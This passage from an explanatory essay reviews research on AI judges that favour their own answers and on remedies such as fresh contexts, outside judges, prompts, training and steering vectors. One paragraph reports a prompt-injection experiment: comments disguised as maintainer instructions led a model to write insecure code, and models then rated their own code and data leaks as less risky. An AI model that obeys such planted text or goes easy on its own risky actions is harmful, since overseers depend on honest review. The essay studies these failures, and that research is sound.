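The researchers conclude that the judge chooses the answer it agrees with once the two no longer differ in style. That is plausible, since the judge had already chosen the wrong option when it answered the question itself. But a model asked to paraphrase an argument it disagrees with may also weaken the argument without changing its conclusion. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would help separate these explanations.

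In another test, Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct option with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with an explanation written by the rival. The three stronger models then chose the correct option more often. Mahbub and Feng take this as a preference for the judge's own writing over its earlier opinion, though strong models may also write better explanations.

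Disguising answers also has a drawback when the judge's own answer is right. Across all the questions with one right and one wrong answer, swapping synonyms made six of nine judges more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Some judges may not need disguised answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their check to three judges on the same reading task, only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. The two smaller judges favoured the other models' wrong answers.

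### The same judge without the memory

A person can see her manuscript afresh after setting it aside for a month, but she will still know that she wrote it. A model can judge its work immediately in a new context that contains no record of the model having produced it.

This removed most of the problem when models graded their own code. Khullar and colleagues found larger effects when safety was at stake. In one experiment, they led a model to write insecure code by hiding comments in a program, disguised as instructions from its maintainers. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it was presented as the model's own earlier work. In another experiment, a model with access to a company's email could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the same leak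 was presented as something it had just done.

A fresh context should remove any bias that depends on a record in the conversation. This includes Gemma's extra confidence in a latitude answer it could see, and the higher grades for a patch in the model's own turn. A fresh context should also remove the effect of having just written an essay for or against Putin, as long as the essay isn't in the new conversation.

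Hiding who wrote an answer and the exchanges that produced it probably won't remove a model's preference for its own style, or help it catch a mistake it would make again. The judges in the medical study and the reading task already worked under these conditions, and most of them still favoured their own answers. A model can also still find out that an answer is its own, for example if the system prompt names the model and the answer is signed with that name. An agent that keeps notes between conversations may read in them that it wrote the report.

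Deleting a model's earlier answer can also make the model easier to mislead, as happened when Gemma received contrary advice in the latitude experiment. A fresh judge that reads a critic's objections may therefore accept bad ones. Having the judge grade the work before reading the objections might be better, but giving a grade first could make it too reluctant to change it.

### When the biased judge makes fewer mistakes

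The best model has no equally capable outside judge, so removing its bias may mean using a weaker judge. Suppose such a model and a rival answer 100 questions, and each gives the better answer to 50 of them. When the model judges the answers, it gets 2 of the 50 questions wrong where its own answer is better, and 10 of the 50 where the rival's is better. An outside judge favours neither but gets 24 of the 100 wrong, compared with the model's 12.

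| | The model judges | The outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when the model's answer is better | 2 | 12 |
| Mistakes when the rival's answer is better | 10 | 12 |
| All mistakes | 12 | 24 |
| Votes for the model | 58 | 50 |

The biased judge is better for picking the better answer to each question, because it makes half as many mistakes. The outside judge is better for finding out which model is better, because its mistakes cancel out and it correctly puts the two models level. If the rival gave the better answer to 52 of the questions, the outside judge would on average put the rival ahead by 51 to 49, while the biased judge would put itself ahead by 56 to 44.

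A majority vote of five outside judges of the same quality would make only about 9 mistakes if their errors were unrelated, but 24, as many as one judge alone, if they all erred on the same questions. Kohli's results suggest that judges' errors on real panels are well short of independent.

DeepSeek-V3 showed this trade-off in Mahbub and Feng's experiments. It was a more accurate judge overall than Llama 4 Scout, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong. It also estimated that it beat the other models 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%.

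Like a human newcomer, a model brought in to judge can lack facts it needs. A reviewer that sees only a patch may not know that the user ruled out the obvious solution an hour earlier. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the record of the work into the new context along with the action to be judged. This preserves the facts, but a long record also gives the judge more text in its own style.

Changing loan officers can also leave a bank unable to tell who is to blame for a failed loan, which gives both officers less reason to work hard. According to *Costs of Job Rotation*, this happens because others can't verify some of what an officer knows, such as an impression of a borrower's character. A model doesn't shirk in this sense, but a similar difficulty arises when one model judges from another's summary. If the judgment is wrong, developers need the full record to find out which model made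 the mistake.

Outside judging also takes more computation. For the 620 medical questions, eight judges produced 4,960 rankings instead of the 620 a single judge would have produced. Showing each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments. A fresh context needs no second model, but the software has to process the material from the beginning. If the model grades its work in the same conversation, the software can reuse stored calculations, which is one reason developers may be tempted to do it that way.

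## Can a biased judge be instructed or trained out of it?

Using another judge costs money and can lose information, so developers would often rather correct the judge they have. The cheapest way to do that is to tell it to be fair.

### Instructions to be fair

Telling people to be fair and unbiased does little to reduce their bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this instruction with a more specific one. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research on both sides. People in this position tend to find more faults in the research that contradicts their views. The experimenters asked one group to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and another to consider at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The second instruction, known as "consider the opposite",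 reduced the bias more. It also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of somebody's personality.

Most people told to be fair probably think they already are, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do. When they are asked to consider the opposite, they think of facts they would otherwise have missed.

Models respond to instructions to be fair much as people do. Lehr and colleagues told models to be "neutral and unbiased" when rating job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. In five of six tests, the models favoured whatever matched their assigned name as much as they did without the instruction, and in the sixth they favoured it only slightly less. Overall, they favoured the matching option 65.6% of the time without the instruction and 64.9% with it. A neutral judge would favour it 50% of the time.

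Khullar and colleagues also tried phrases such as "judge this fairly" when models graded code, and the grades hardly changed. But they used these phrases in a fresh context, where there was little bias to remove. The phrases may or may not have more effect when the code is in the model's own turn.

A warning about the specific bias did no better. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They counted a vote for itself as unjustified if most of a panel of three other models preferred GPT-3.5's summary. A warning that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs reversed none of these votes. But the warning also told the model to keep choosing its own summary if it felt that summary was "objectively better", and a judge that overrates its own work will feel that it is. The result may also be unreliable,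 because the paper reports that the same warning reversed every justified vote the model had cast for itself, and it is hard to see how one warning could do both.

So telling a judge to "be fair" fails with models as it does with people. "Consider the opposite" remains untested against self-preference in models. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes a similar question from research on people as a prompt for models, but none of these experiments put such a question to a judge that favoured its own answer. The closest match to Lord and colleagues' instruction would be to ask the judge whether it would have given the same grade if the other model had written the same answer.

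### One criterion at a time

Breaking a judgment into parts also gives the judge something specific to do. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people relied less on intuition when they split a complex decision into simpler ones. Yang's team measured the bias of 20 LLM judges, then tried this approach on models.

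The researchers used only pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, out of ten. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted how often it picked its own answer both times. From this they subtracted how often it picked a comparison answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time and the comparison answer 43.4% of the time, a bias of 30.7 percentage points.

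To reduce the bias, the researchers had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on at least three of the five won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with a clear bias. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat with a bias of about 21 points.

The human remedy of considering the opposite transfers in part to AI judges. The method may work because the judge, like a person, has to look for ways the other answer is better. But the paper describes the original procedure in two ways, as a direct choice between two answers and as separate scores for each. If the judges originally gave separate scores, some of the improvement may have come from comparing the answers directly.

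### Better judgment or just giving in?

Eight of Yang and colleagues' 20 judges favoured their own answers, but nine favoured other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3% of the time and the comparison answer 42.2% of the time. A prompt to doubt its own work would presumably make such a judge favour other models' answers even more. Even a judge that does favour its own answers might not judge any better after such a prompt, and might just switch to the other answer, as many models do when an adviser disagrees.

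An experimenter can tell whether a prompt makes a judge more careful or only makes it vote for itself less often by checking the votes that were right as well as those that were wrong. Suppose a judge votes for its own answer in 100 comparisons, and an answer key shows that 60 of those votes were right and 40 wrong. One prompt makes it look at the answers more carefully, while another only makes it switch half of its votes to the other answer, whether they were right or wrong.

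| | Prompt that improves judgment | Prompt that causes giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong votes corrected, out of 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Right votes abandoned, out of 60 | 6 | 30 |
| Correct votes afterwards, out of 100 | 74 | 50 |

Both prompts correct half of the mistakes, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only this figure. The second might even look better in a study that measured only how often the judge voted for itself, because it reduces those votes to 50, which is closer to the 60 the judge deserves than the 74 left by the first.

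The experimenter should also use the same prompt when the judge compares two other models' answers. If its verdicts change just as often, the prompt has made them less stable in general and has had no specific effect on the judge's preference for its own work.

### Telling a model to be rational

Some instructions describe a role instead of asking for fairness. People became less loss-averse when Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2009) asked them to think like a trader and treat each gamble as one of many.

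Bini and colleagues tried something similar on their twelve models. Before the questions, they told each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, though the evidence for the second increase is weaker. When they told the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors, the share on preference questions fell by 3.9 points.

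These shifts are small and almost equal in opposite directions, which suggests that the models were partly acting out their assigned roles. In the rational role, their responses also described using analytical thinking 11.4 points more often, but acting out the role of a rational investor would produce that result too.

Bini and colleagues also tried more detailed instructions, telling the model to list the possible outcomes, calculate how much each was worth to the investor, weight these values by probability and add them up. This did not reduce the biases on three questions taken from prospect theory. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which also measured loss aversion in models, found that prompts changed their behaviour only in some cases. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, note that existing remedies tend either to work only for certain biases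 or to need long inputs or outputs.

Instructions to be rational therefore transfer partly, and their effect on older models is small. Bini and colleagues did not ask any model to price something it owned or to judge its own work.

### Does more thought help?

People often think harder when they expect to have to justify a judgment. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that this makes people more self-critical only if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed and care about how they reached their judgment. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed to a position tend to use the extra thought to defend it.

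In an experiment that Tetlock reported in 1983, people who read the evidence in a criminal case tended to give too much weight to whatever came first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out only afterward did not.

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less inclined to keep investing in a failing product if they expected others to judge how they had made the decision, not just how it turned out.

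Khullar and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could write out before rating the security risk of its own code. More reasoning did not consistently make the model less lenient towards that code. Its leniency weakened in some cases, perhaps because the longer reasoning made the code seem less like something it had just produced.

Chen and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B in *Beyond the Surface* and got mixed results. The ordinary chat model voted for its own answers 2.6 percentage points more often than the gold judges did. Of the two models trained to reason, one showed a larger bias of 4.8 points, and the other, QwQ-32B, showed only 0.6. But the gold judges preferred QwQ's answers 92.4% of the time, so its bias could not have exceeded 7.6 points.

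The research on people suggests why extra reasoning failed to help with code. The model had already written the patch when it began to reason about the risk, and people who have committed themselves tend to think of ways to defend their position. In a better test, the model would be told in one group of trials, before it writes anything, that a reviewer with unknown views will check both its grade and its reasons. In a second group, it would get the same notice only after finishing the patch. If models are like people here, only the early notice should help.

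Extra thought alone does not reliably transfer as a remedy. No judge in these experiments was told that it would have to justify its grades, so the effect of accountability is untested.

### Practice at trading

Experienced traders seem less reluctant to part with what they own. For *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two pieces of memorabilia and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Nearly half of the professional dealers did, compared with just under a quarter of the non-dealers. Among the non-dealers, frequent traders also swapped more readily than occasional ones. In a later study, List found that experienced card traders also showed little reluctance to swap mugs and chocolate bars, so the effect of experience wasn't limited to goods they knew well.

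These results don't prove that practice reduces the endowment effect, because people who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers and to stay in business. List addressed this objection in 2011 by giving randomly chosen people more trading experience, and they too became more willing to swap.

Dealers also buy things to sell them. Under Ericson and Fuster's formula, expecting to give something up could by itself make a dealer more willing to swap it, even if she was as loss-averse as anyone else.

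Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard offered another explanation in 2010. They made some people trade in several practice rounds and let others choose whether to trade. Afterwards, the people who had been forced to trade were no longer reluctant to swap, but the others still were. Engelmann and Hollard argue that practice removes a fear of trading, such as the fear of a bad deal, and that people who always keep what they have never get this practice.

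This remedy is untested on models. They may have little endowment effect to correct, because the small open models that priced mugs offered more as buyers than they asked as sellers. A model would also need further training or a record in its context to learn from practice. Engelmann and Hollard's design would be easy to adapt. An experimenter could make a model swap several items in one conversation, then give it a choice and see whether it keeps or swaps the next one.

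### Training against bias

A single lesson can reduce some biases in people for months. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either play a computer game or watch a video about biases. Players made biased judgments, then received personal feedback and more practice. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% at both points.

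The lessons covered six biases, including anchoring, confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, but not choice-supportive bias or the endowment effect. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people, and it may be why the instruction to "be fair" has so little effect.

The closest equivalent for models concerns social stereotypes. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) taught three models five methods that reduce stereotyped thinking in people. They gave the models examples in the prompt, trained them on such examples, or guided them through revising their own answers. Guided revision, alone or after training, did best on average in a comparison that included eleven other methods. Some of the benefit carried over to kinds of stereotype the models had not practised on, where bias fell by up to 14.8%.

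Guided revision consists of instructions, as did the reminders that failed to make judges fairer. It may work better because it gives the model a procedure to follow, as "consider the opposite" does for people. Debiasing training transfers in part for stereotypes, but its effect on self-preference is untested.

Chen and colleagues tried a different kind of training on self-preference itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of example conversations, expecting their answers and standards to become more alike. Llama's measured bias fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. (The paper attributes the starting figures to the companies' own chat versions, but it gives 6.1 and 7.6 for those elsewhere, so they probably belong to the models before post-training.)

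Training can narrow the gap between a judge's votes and the gold votes without making the judge fairer. If the judge and the model it is compared with learn to write almost the same answers, the judge has little of its own to favour. An experimenter could test for this by having the judge compare its answers with those of a third model that had different training. If the bias returned, the training had only made the first two models more alike.

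Rewriting both answers in one style has a similar limit. In Chen and colleagues' test, rewriting in a humorous style lowered Qwen2.5-7B's bias from 8.4 points to 5.9 and the 72B version's from 2.0 to 1.2. Mahbub and Feng argue that disguising the answers can't remove self-preference completely, because the judge's verdict would have to be independent of what it believes to be correct. Such a judge would be useless, so correcting some of the remaining bias requires improving the judge's knowledge. People have no close equivalent of either remedy.

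### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also leave a model's training and instructions alone and change its internal activity while it judges. Barzdukas and colleagues did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activity at one stage of processing. In the simpler version, they recorded the activity when the judge voted fairly and when it unfairly favoured its own summary, then took the difference between the averages:

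steering vector = average activity in fair votes − average activity in biased votes.

The other version started with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly adjusted it to make votes for the rival's summary more likely in biased cases. It needed far fewer examples.

They compared both versions with preference training, which adjusts the model itself to make the panel's choice more likely and the other choice less likely. In some tests, the judge saw labels identifying which summary was its own. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original vote.

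| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Average difference, labels hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average difference, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, labels hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

A successful method would have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two. Three of the four steering results reach 97% in the first column, but they also reverse many good votes. The average difference mostly makes the judge vote for the other model, regardless of which summary is better. With labels shown, the adjusted vector turns most of the justified votes for the rival into votes for the judge's own summary, which is the opposite of what it was meant to do.

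The judge in the earlier example was right in 60 of its 100 votes for itself. Preference training would raise that number to about 73. Steering with the average difference would lower it to 47 with labels hidden and 43 with labels shown. Steering with the adjusted vector and labels hidden would raise it to 71, but would also make half of the judge's correct votes for the rival wrong. So preference training is the better remedy, although it looks half as effective as steering in the first column. The figures may somewhat overstate its benefit, because the researchers trained the model on all three kinds of vote and may have tested it on some of the same examples.

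The panel's "unjustified" labels are also in doubt. Human reviewers agreed with 80.2% of the 283 panel decisions they checked, but with only 43.8% of those that marked the judge's vote as unjustified. In most of those cases, they agreed with the judge's vote, so reversing it would have made the result worse by their standards.

The version with labels had another problem, because its prompt told the judge to take its "own writing preferences" into account. A judge that followed this instruction would favour its own summary even if it had no other bias. The research on people has no remedy comparable to steering.
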